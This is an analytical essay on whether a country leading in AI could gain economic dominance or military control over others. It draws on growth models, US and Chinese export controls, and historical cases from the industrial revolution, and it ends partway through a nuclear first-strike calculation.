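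His other assumptions are just as important. He assumes that AI can do all human work and that it does what its operators intend, without accidents, misuse or loss of control. If people remain partly irreplaceable, the size and timing of the gaps change, but dominance can still result. He also assumes there are no third parties, so no other country can ally with the follower or sell it what the leader withholds.

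### Whether a follower could stop it

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower fights back once the leader is five times as rich. One strategy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and slows its construction of new capacity. The strongest version averted the hundredfold gap in 11.5% of the runs with self-improving AI and 92.8% of the runs without it. Where it failed, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving AI and 6.9 years without.

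The other strategy, "ecosystem containment", uses shared standards, certification and rules on government purchasing to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. It did much worse, averting the outcome in 0.8% and 19.3% of runs. It weakens the loop between deployment and learning, but that loop was rarely the main cause of the outcome.

Acting early helped more than acting forcefully. In runs with self-improving AI, strong denial averted about a quarter of the hundredfold income gaps if it began while the gap was still small. This gives a follower a reason to act before it knows whether the leader is pulling away, and so to treat a temporary lead as a permanent threat. The simulations also assume that a country with a fifth of its rival's income can deny that rival anything at all, which would be true only if it controlled something the leader could not easily get elsewhere.

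### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson makes a simpler argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. AI that can do all work, including physical work, could change this, because a country could then use its output to make more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. In Davidson's illustration, an economy three times as big grows three times as fast, so the largest economy eventually produces nearly all of the world's output.

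The United States has about 25% of world output, so size alone would not favour it. Other countries could trade with one another and, as the larger combined economy, outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output before size favoured it, and Davidson thinks a lead in AI might be enough to get there.

Suppose that a country with 25% of world output grows 30% a year while everyone else grows 3%. (Growth of more than 30% a year is what Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined as "explosive", though he was writing about the whole world.) Its output starts at one third of everyone else's and rises relative to theirs by a factor of 1.30/1.03 ≈ 1.26 a year. After *t* years the ratio is

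(1/3) × 1.26^*t*

The leader's share of world output reaches half after about 5 years and 90% after about 14. The difference in growth is about the same as in Sytsma's hundredfold runs.

But the calculation requires everyone else to keep growing slowly for all that time. If the rest of the world got the same technology after one year and also began to grow 30% a year, the leader's share would rise from 25% to just under 30% and stay there. Followers catch up with each new AI model within months. They may take longer to build the chips, robots and factories that turn a model into output, but the leader would reach a 90% share only if they took well over a decade.

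Davidson considers this the most serious objection to his own argument, and he expects trade to make the problem worse for the leader. An American company with superhuman AI would have planning and research to sell, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere. The company might teach workers in Germany to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. If only one company had such AI, it could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains, but if several competed, they might have to leave most of the gains to the German firms. At present, three American developers are close to level.

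A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would stop once AI did the research, because there would be no human researchers to hire away or recruit as spies, and AI could be made to keep secrets more reliably than a whole industry of people. That would protect the research, but customers could still learn from the products, and Davidson thinks it unrealistic to keep every chip or robot out of a rival's hands.

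He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would have to forbid its own companies to make very profitable sales, and it might have to do without foreign suppliers. In one of his scenarios, a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts everyone's output to a third. A government might accept this if its economy was about to double every year, but he doubts that the United States is united enough to try. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies, who already produce more than half of world output, would extend today's chip controls and outgrow authoritarian countries together.

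Such a lead could still be temporary. Once technology reached its limits, the leader would stop growing faster than the others, and they would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming energy and materials in space while it was ahead. He also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, which he finds unlikely. In his example, a company with $1 trillion of physical capital would have to double it every month for nine months to overtake the $400 trillion that everyone else owns.

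### Work that AI can't speed up

Many economists doubt that growth of 30% a year is possible, with or without a rival. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links" hold growth back. Automation has raised output because machines take over tasks and improve at them faster than people do, but the tasks people still do limit total output. Suppose AI instantly does nine of the ten hours of work in a job and a person has to do the last hour. The job gets done ten times as fast, and further improvements in the AI won't make it faster.

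In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) infers that growth will not speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Some of these may be physical tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task remains impossible to automate, human labour stays necessary however much computing power there is.

The size of this effect depends on how quickly automation comes. Jones and Tonetti estimate that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30%.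 *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Although mathematics and software don't need factories or mines, AI has repeatedly beaten expectations in both fields, which is a reason to take the faster scenarios seriously.

A separate RAND study estimates that an economy would grow an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster with fully autonomous AI than with AI that only assists people. If only the leader had fully autonomous AI, its lead would build up slowly. The table applies three growth rates to the earlier example, with the rest of the world growing 3% a year throughout.

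| Leader's yearly growth | Years to reach 50% of world output | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Davidson's threshold for explosive growth) | 5 | 14 |
| 13% (Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario for 2040) | 12 | 36 |
| 6.8% (3.8 points above the rest, after RAND) | 30 | 91 |

At the lower rates the leader would still become much richer, but only if it kept its technology to itself for decades, and no AI developer has come close to doing that. Weak links also affect who gets the money. If AI makes thinking cheap but minerals, machinery or skilled manual work remain scarce, buyers will bid up the price of whatever is scarce, which the country with the best AI may not have.

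### What setting the terms would mean

Sytsma points out that a decisive economic advantage does not let a country compel others by force, and that its political effects depend on institutions, deterrence and choices outside his model. To set economic terms for others, the leading country would have to decide who may use its best models and chips, what they pay, which technical standards they follow and what they must do to count as an ally. The United States already does several of these things.

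In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, then lifted the restriction, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*. Controls on chips have lasted longer. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200. The H200 was then about 18 months behind the company's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

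The US conditions on shipping Nvidia's H200 chips to China are a fair example of the terms a leader sets. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists a 25% tariff, a cap on shipments to China at half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, testing in the United States, and checks on the buyers.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department went further and restricted the renting of chips. The new rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", as The Indian Express'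 *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports.

The rule also ranks other countries. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates now need a licence, with exceptions for certain American-linked or pre-approved buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers based in Israel, a close American ally, face immediate disruption unless they already have special approval. The rule also drops an earlier, unenforced control on the weights of advanced models. Washington's leverage therefore rests mainly on chips, which are harder to copy than models.

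There is some tension in the American strategy. The White House wants dominance through technology exports, which would make other countries dependent on American suppliers, while Davidson's route to dominance requires withholding the technology so that others do not grow. A country can do some of both by selling to friends and refusing rivals, as the chip rules do. But this still helps the buyers' economies grow and gives others a reason to build alternatives to the technology it withholds.

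### What China holds

China pushed back on the American terms for the H200. Beijing limited imports of the chip while encouraging companies to use Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, Financial Express reports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, but in November it announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them. American companies can set a price for their chips in China only if customers there are willing to buy. But The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Nvidia chips, so demand for the best American hardware is probably still strong.

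China also has supplies that the United States needs. It produces about 69% of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, electric vehicles, phones and weapons, and has 85% of the world's capacity to process them, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025). In 2024, it supplied 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025).

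In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Ten days later China announced much wider controls, which would have covered foreign goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

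Neither side fully carried out its threat. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended its new controls for a year. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) reports that the United States agreed in return to delay its ownership rule. The United States, the leader in AI, thus put off one of its technology controls because China, a follower, could cut off its minerals. This resembles the denial strategy in Sytsma's simulations, though China used it while the gap was still small, and more as a bargaining threat than as a lasting blockade.

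China has kept the option of using this threat. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of the rare-earth controls only until 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, explains in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and that the ban on sales to the American military remains.

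On 16 October 2026 China proposed to add AI itself to its list of restricted exports. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Until recently the list consisted mostly of ways to process rare earths and make magnets and batteries. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes it as "a toolbox of weaponizable dependencies". China's commerce ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. A licensing system would serve that aim and also give China leverage over countries that depend on its exports.

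A large model would need an export licence if it had at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), if its training took at least 10^26 calculations, or if it ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Four Chinese models already meet the size threshold, but none meets the computing threshold. The largest training runs in China have used about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of that threshold, which is one sign of how short of chips Chinese developers are.

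This is weaker leverage than China has in minerals. Businesses outside China use its models heavily because they are cheap, but they could switch to American open-weight models that are some months further behind, or pay more for closed ones. The draft would also exempt models already published and grant automatic licences for some open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A buyer who loses access to the next Chinese model can therefore keep using the last one, whereas a factory that loses its supply of gallium has to stop once its stocks run out.

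The United States and China are both trying to depend less on each other. Western governments are paying for new metal refineries, though in late 2025 Tom's Hardware expected none to reach full scale within a year. Beijing keeps steering its companies towards Chinese chips. For now, American developers can have the best models and still depend on China for the metals in their hardware. If the United States replaced those supplies before China could make chips as good as Nvidia's, it would be much freer to set terms. China would gain the same advantage if it matched Nvidia first.

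## Industrial technologies that upset established economies

Steam engines and spinning machines were the last technologies to put a few countries far ahead of all the others. Britain industrialised first. By 1860 it governed India, once the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth, and had twice gone to war to open China's ports. Many people in the AI debate treat this as a precedent and expect a country that holds back from AI to fare as badly as craft economies did against industrial ones.

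The White House's economists ask whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence but take no position. In the studies they collect, estimates of AI's boost to output range from about 1% to more than 45%. The economists do suggest that the European Union is likely to lag, since private investors put roughly $50 billion into AI there between 2013 and 2024, compared with more than $470 billion in the United States. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, expect AI to become "a potent new sorting mechanism in geopolitics", though perhaps later than enthusiasts think.

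The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) uses the same history to warn the leader that being ahead has "induced complacency, much as the United Kingdom lost its grip on industrial leadership."

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated industrial output per person in each country, on a scale that puts Britain in 1900 at 100. These are some of his figures, as Macmillan reproduces them:

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany | China | India |
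|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 1800 | 16 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 1830 | 25 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 1860 | 64 | 21 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| 1880 | 87 | 38 | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| 1900 | 100 | 69 | 52 | 3 | 1 |
| 1913 | 115 | 126 | 85 | 3 | 2 |

In 1750 Britain manufactured perhaps 1.4 times as much per person as India, and in 1900 about 100 times as much, though the early figures are rough. Manufacturing output per person in India and China also fell in absolute terms. The United States started behind both countries but had overtaken Britain by 1913.

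### British cotton and Indian cloth

India was the first mover in cotton. Before the machines of the 1760s and 1770s, only Indian spinners could make cotton yarn strong enough for the lengthwise threads of a cloth, so Europeans had to mix cotton with linen. Broadberry and Gupta describe in *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence* how Indian fabrics and patterns became fashionable in Britain and gave British manufacturers models to imitate.

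They could not imitate it by hand at a competitive price. British wages in the early eighteenth century were more than four times Indian wages, according to Broadberry and Gupta (2009), in *Lancashire, India, and shifting competitive advantage in cotton textiles, 1700–1850*, who argue that this pushed British manufacturers towards machines. A column by the economic historian Bishnupriya Gupta in Ideas for India gives the hours of work it took to spin 100 pounds of cotton:

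- in India, by the traditional method: 10,000
- on Crompton's mule, a British spinning machine, in 1780: 2,000
- on Roberts's automatic mule in 1825: 125

Gupta puts British wages at five times Indian wages, so the mule of 1780 only brought British labour costs level with India's (5 × 2,000 = 10,000 Indian hours). By 1825 the British figure had fallen to 5 × 125 = 625, a sixteenth of the Indian cost, excluding the cost of the machines. This fits the dates in Broadberry and Gupta's account, where the advantage began to move to Britain late in the eighteenth century but high raw cotton prices delayed the rest of the shift until after the Napoleonic Wars.

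India's textile industry lost foreign customers before it lost domestic ones. *Globalization and the Great Divergence* (Williamson 2008) reports that Indian textiles made up about 38% of the West African trade in the 1730s, 22% in the 1780s and 3% in the 1840s. India was still a net exporter of textiles in 1800, but net imports supplied 5% of its home market by 1833 and 58% to 65% by 1877. Hand spinners suffered before hand weavers, who could buy cheap British yarn and keep working for a while.

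Machines explain only part of India's industrial decline. Its share of world manufacturing fell from 24.5% in 1750 to 19.7% in 1800, before British factory goods flooded the market. Williamson, building on his work with David Clingingsmith, blames the break-up of the Mughal Empire and more frequent droughts. Both raised grain prices, which pushed up wages and therefore the cost of making cloth.

The rest of the explanation is political. Between 1701 and 1722 Parliament shut Indian cottons out of the British market to protect local producers. After the East India Company conquered Bengal in 1757, it bought Indian cloth with land taxes collected in India. When India later became an importer of British cloth, its British rulers gave Indian weavers no such protection.

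Britain could dictate terms to India because it ruled the country. Its rule began decades before its machines could spin yarn more cheaply than Indian hand spinners, so it did not owe this power to industrial machinery. The historian Daniel Headrick, in *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to his book *Power over Peoples* (2010), credits the conquest of India to tactics and organisation rather than better weapons.

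Other countries help separate the two causes. During the nineteenth century, Indian producers lost about 68 percentage points of their home textile market to imports. Producers in the Ottoman Empire, which was not a colony, lost about 73 points, though an 1838 treaty with Britain kept Ottoman import duties low. Mexican producers lost only 15 points, and Mexico set its own tariffs. Williamson, however, attributes Mexico's smaller loss to the weaker pull of commodity exports on its workers.

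The loss of the textile trade was hard on Indian weavers, but Gupta finds that it did not change India's average living standards much, and that industrial exports were less than 5% of Indian output even at their peak. Stagnant farming later did far more damage. Williamson sees more potential for long-run harm, because a country without industry may miss the learning and investment that industry brings. From the 1860s, Indian merchants built their own steam-powered mills and began to win back the home market without protective tariffs.

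### German indigo and Indian planters

Germany's synthetic indigo comes closest to showing the effect of technology alone, because Germany had no power over India. Indigo is a blue dye, and until the 1890s most of the world's supply came from plants grown in India, largely on estates run by British planters. The German chemist Adolf von Baeyer had made indigo in a laboratory by 1880. The chemical company BASF spent 17 years and about 18 million marks developing a process cheap enough to compete with the natural dye, and began selling synthetic indigo in 1897. World production of natural indigo fell from about 19,000 tonnes that year to about 1,000 tonnes in 1914.

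Britain had the world's largest navy and ruled India, where the crop was grown, but it could not save the indigo trade. Colonial power did affect who bore the losses when the trade collapsed. In Champaran, in northern India, planters passed their losses on to tenant farmers by raising rents, which led to Mohandas Gandhi's first major campaign in India in 1917.

German companies earned a great deal from this lead, and their customers got cheaper dye, but the lead gave the companies little power to dictate to others. In 1907 Britain passed a law that threatened foreign patent holders with the loss of their patents if they did not manufacture in Britain, so Hoechst, another German company, built an indigo works at Ellesmere Port, near Liverpool. Germany's hold on indigo ended after less than two decades, when the First World War cut off German supplies. Britain took over the works, and Indian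 growers had a few good years.

The English chemist William Perkin discovered mauve, the first commercially successful synthetic dye, in London in 1856, but by 1914 German companies made more than four fifths of the world's dyes.

### Steam gunboats and Qing China

The First Opium War roughly resembles Amodei's image of medieval swordsmen facing Marines. In June 1840 a British fleet of 48 ships arrived off Canton to demand, among other things, payment for opium that Chinese officials had seized. An 1847 report to the British government, cited by MIT Visualizing Cultures, gives 69 British combat deaths and an estimated 18,000 to 20,000 Chinese casualties.

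The most famous British ship was the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer owned by the East India Company. The Victorian Web describes it as a flat-bottomed vessel 184 feet long that needed at most six feet of water, so it could cross the sandbars and mudflats that kept large warships out of Chinese rivers. It could also tow those warships into range of the forts. On 7 January 1841 it helped capture two forts near Canton in about an hour. The British had 38 wounded, and perhaps 500 or more Chinese died.

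*Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of a 1979 article by Headrick, calls the steamboat "a major factor" in the British victory, but there must have been others. At the same place in November 1839, two British sailing ships had beaten 29 Chinese vessels without any steamers. Britain also drew a large share of its troops from India, which it had already conquered. In general, Headrick considers technology necessary but not sufficient for the European conquests of the nineteenth century.

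China's leaders also had bad information. Lin Zexu, the commissioner at Canton, reported the defeat of 1839 to the emperor as a victory, and the court grasped the danger only when the British fleet approached Beijing. Governments today would be better informed about a rival's AI, but they could make a similar mistake if the rival kept its best models secret.

In July 1842 the British reached the point where the Grand Canal, which carried supplies to the north, meets the Yangzi River. China gave in. Under the treaty that USC US-China Institute's *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842* reproduces, it agreed to:

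- pay $21 million: $12 million for the cost of the war, $6 million for the opium and $3 million for merchants' debts
- open five ports to British traders
- give up Hong Kong island
- charge a "fair and regular Tariff" on trade at those ports

Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a leader dictating terms. Britain and other powers added further "unequal treaties" and kept them until the Second World War, about a century later. The commercial rewards disappointed many British merchants. In 1852 W. H. Mitchell, a British official in Hong Kong, reported that ten years of open ports had done little to increase sales of British manufactures, because Chinese households still made their own sturdy cloth.

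The steamers were hard to copy. Chinese engineers who tried in the following decades lacked the machine tools and the skill in technical drawing. But Headrick warns against treating the Opium War as a general rule, and writes that power over people is "often ephemeral". By about 1900 other peoples were acquiring modern rifles and learning European tactics, and after 1945 insurgents defeated countries that had complete control of the air.

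### Japan catches up

Of the four countries, Japan came closest to holding back on purpose. Its rulers had restricted foreign trade and travel for more than two centuries when American steamships arrived in 1853. Within a few years Japan too had signed unequal treaties, which eventually limited most of its import duties to about 5%. Like India, it had almost no tariff protection against British cotton, but it kept its own government.

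After 1868, Japan's Meiji government hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and built schools. In 1883 the Osaka Spinning Company opened a steam-powered mill, which it ran day and night. Its machines, bought from Platt Brothers of Oldham, near Manchester, had 10,500 spindles, each spinning one thread. By 1897 Japan exported more cotton yarn than it imported, though it did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911.

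| Cotton spindles, millions | Britain | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 40.5 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| 1910 | 53.4 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| 1925 | 57.2 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 1935 | 42.7 | 9.6 | 9.9 |

In 1933 Japan overtook Britain as the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth. It did so with fewer spindles, partly because its mills ran each one for longer and paid lower wages. Technology had earlier moved from Britain to Japan, but in 1929 the British firm Platt Brothers bought the rights to an automatic loom from the Japanese inventor Sakichi Toyoda's company.

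India adopted the machines under colonial rule and had more spindles than Japan until the 1930s. But Gupta finds that colonial rule harmed India in other ways. The colonial government spent very little on primary schools, and Indian mills relied heavily on European technicians. Japan's state could train its own people and choose what to import. It also used force, and after defeating China in 1895 it took Taiwan and a large indemnity and won foreigners the right to open factories in Chinese ports.

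Britain led the cotton trade for about 160 years after Richard Arkwright built his first water-powered mill in 1771. The lead was so valuable because Britain had no serious Asian competitor for more than a century of that time. But Japan, which had shut itself off from most foreign trade and started a century late, still overtook Britain within 50 years of starting.

### Britain's bans on exporting know-how

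Britain had tried to keep its methods at home. A 1719 law made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad, and in 1774 Parliament banned the export of cotton and linen machinery. Later laws covered more kinds of equipment.

Britain's restrictions on the spread of its textile technology did not work for long. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789, reportedly posing as a farm labourer. By the end of 1790 he had Arkwright-style spinning machines running in Rhode Island, about 21 years after Arkwright's patent. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machines in Belgium by 1799. The Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills between 1810 and 1812, memorised what he could of the power loom and had a working version by 1814.

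Parliament lifted the ban on artisans emigrating in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. Enforcement had never worked well, and British machine builders wanted the foreign orders. Companies like Platt Brothers could then openly equip Britain's future competitors. The bans may have delayed foreign competition by some years, though it is hard to say how many, because foreigners also lacked the workshops and mechanics to make good use of a smuggled machine.

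The leaks resemble those in AI, where employees carry ideas between companies and customers can learn from what they buy. American controls on chips are more likely to work than Britain's laws were, because a chip factory is too complex to memorise. But they face the same pressure from companies that want to sell.

### Being first or spreading it widely

Britain lost its overall industrial lead to the United States, which had invented neither the steam engine nor the spinning machine. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, draws on cases like this to argue that a country's rise depends on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology, one that can improve many industries, such as electricity. The usual account is that a country rises by dominating the important new industries of its time while profits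 are high. Spreading a general-purpose technology takes decades and depends more on ordinary engineers than on star inventors.

Ding tests the idea on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France was strong in science, but Britain did well because it had a large supply of mechanics who could put iron machinery to use across many trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, including synthetic dyes, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the third, Japan captured much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because the United States trained more software engineers and used computers in more of its economy.

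Others have reached similar conclusions about AI. Mazarr writes in RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* that countries that lead the new era "will not merely have the best AI models", and he recommends teaching AI skills across society and reforming institutions to use them. White House economists note that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that businesses had bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

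If Ding is right, the economic case for racing is much weaker than it looks. A country could slow the development of new models for a year and lose little, as long as its businesses, hospitals and schools kept learning to use the models they already had.

The most serious objection is that Ding's mechanism depends on human labor. Electricity and computers spread slowly because people had to train engineers, redesign factories and retrain staff. AI that could do skilled work would do the engineering itself, and a developer could run as many copies as its chips allowed. The country with the best model might then also be the fastest to spread it, which would make being first an important advantage.

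The objection is stronger the more of the work of adoption AI can do. It is strongest for software, where an AI agent can rewrite a company's systems itself, and weaker where people have to rebuild a factory, change a law or win patients' trust. Ding's theory also rests on three episodes, and in the first, the country that spread the technology best had also invented much of it. The theory is a better guide to AI that assists people than to AI that replaces them.

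### Where the analogy fits AI, and where it doesn't

Like the hand spinners, people who sell work that a machine can do for a sixteenth of the cost will lose most of their customers, whatever their government decides about building such machines. India, which now exports software and office services, could go through this again with AI. Cheap AI would also help the businesses that buy it, as cheap British yarn helped Indian weavers for a time.

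India and Qing China did not lead in machinery and then choose to slow down, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens when a leader holds back. A United States that paced its AI development would be closer to Britain, which lost first place and kept getting richer. But Britain lost it to a mostly friendly country, and people who argue for racing worry about losing to one that isn't.

AI is advancing so fast that delay is more dangerous than the dates in these cases suggest. Between 1780 and 1825, the labour needed to spin a pound of cotton in Britain fell 16-fold, which is four halvings in 45 years. By METR's measure, the length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled every 3.6 months, or four times in just over 14 months. Task length is not productivity, so the comparison is loose, but a country that stopped advancing for 14 months while its rivals continued might be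 like a mill owner in 1825 still using the machines of 1780.

AI is also copied faster than earlier industrial technologies, which works against the leader. Arkwright's spinning machines took about two decades to reach America through Slater, and the Osaka mill opened more than a century after Arkwright's. Followers in AI match a given model within about three to ten months. In that time, the length of the tasks the leader's models can complete doubles one to three times. This puts the follower at a disadvantage, but a far smaller one than the 80-fold gap between Indian hand spinners and the automatic mule. Chips are an exception to this fast copying, and a country without enough of them could be stuck for years, like the Chinese engineers who lacked machine tools.

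Spinning machines, synthetic dyes and steamers did not improve themselves the way AI might. Machine tools helped make better machine tools, but people had to design each generation, and those people could take their knowledge abroad, as happened when British spinning technology reached Rhode Island. If AI takes over the research, as RAND assumes in describing feedback loops, a leader might extend its lead faster than Britain did. The industrial cases can't show whether that will happen.

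These cases are least useful for judging the danger a technology poses to the country that leads in it. Early mills maimed workers and employed children, and an explosion at BASF's works at Oppau in 1921 killed more than 500 people. Terrible as these harms were, they did not threaten the survival of the countries that industrialised. A member of Parliament in 1780 did not have to weigh the threat of French competition against the risk that spinning machines would escape their owners' control.

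## Whether a lead could bring military and political control

The third premise is that a lead in AI may bring military and political power. A modest version is easy to accept, because better AI would help almost any army plan, aim and repair, so the first country to have it would fight better for a while. But people who call for racing usually mean that the leader could make every other country, including those with nuclear weapons, obey it.

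### What makes an advantage decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". A project with this advantage would not have to use it. If it did, it could form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination, according to Katja Grace's summary of his chapter in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* counts both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as singletons.

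Several lesser kinds of power are easy to confuse with this one:

| Position | What it allows | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military superiority | Winning most battles against a rival | Whether the loser obeys afterwards | The United States in Afghanistan |
| Deterrence | Keeping a stronger state from invading by threatening unbearable harm | Most disputes short of invasion | North Korea against the United States |
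| Economic dominance | Outspending others and setting terms of trade | Whether others can still defend themselves | The leader in Sytsma's hundredfold runs |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Overruling every rival at once | Whether the holder chooses to use it | None so far |

Destroying the world is also easier than ruling it. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require safety from any present or future attack. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog series by pimpale, sets a more testable standard. The holder must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly be willing to do so. Willingness matters because a plague that killed nearly everyone else might be useful to a terrorist group but not to a democracy.

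Amodei's stated goal sounds weaker than domination. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to reach "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that support it. Such superiority need not be equivalent to Bostrom's term, although Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats it that way. A coalition could be strong enough to win any war that others started and still be unable to dictate how Beijing governs China. Mateusz's examples support the distinction, since the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but, in his view, failed in all three.

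Commenters on Grace's summary cite the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas as a real case of decisive advantage. In each case, a few hundred Spaniards brought down an empire of millions, but they had help from European diseases and many local allies.

### Routes from AI to military power

Cyber operations need the least new hardware. Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* warns that powerful enough AI could break into any computer system, according to UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*. An attacker with that ability might disable an enemy's radar or cut its commanders off from their forces. The July 2026 tests of Kimi K3 on Chrome suggest that a lead of a few months already makes a large difference in cyber operations.

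Another route is faster weapons research. According to a summary of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage by speeding up all of science and technology. Generous, Cook and Pruet work at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Their paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) argues that AI has produced some results decades earlier than past rates of progress would have predicted. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein shapes would not have matched the accuracy of Google's AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times as fast as traditional ones, a gain that better chips alone would not have brought until 2045.

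These jumps are impressive, but neither produced a weapon. As of November 2025, Generous and his co-authors knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that a country with such a breakthrough would probably keep it secret.

AI could also control enormous numbers of weapons. UIC Law Library quotes Amodei's fear of "a swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones". A country could copy a good AI pilot onto every drone it built, whereas human soldiers are scarce and need years of training.

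The most consequential way a lead in AI could bring control is by neutralizing an enemy's nuclear forces. Nuclear powers deter one another because each could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, which is known as mutually assured destruction. An attacker could try to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders who would order it, destroying the weapons before launch or shooting them down in flight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write that AI might make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines. They expect that even a mistaken belief that a rival had this ability could push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert.

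### Why retaliation is hard to rule out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Call the value of winning *V*, the damage from retaliation *D* and the cost of the attack itself *I*. If π is the chance that the attack destroys the whole enemy arsenal, the attacker breaks even when

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0

The prize must therefore be worth at least

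*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Suppose the defender has 200 weapons, each of which the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying. To destroy them all it has to succeed 200 times, so a 99% chance against each gives π = 0.99^200 ≈ 0.13. With *D* set at 100 and *I* at 1, the results are:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 200 | Smallest prize worth the attack |
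|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 654 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 23 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 3 |

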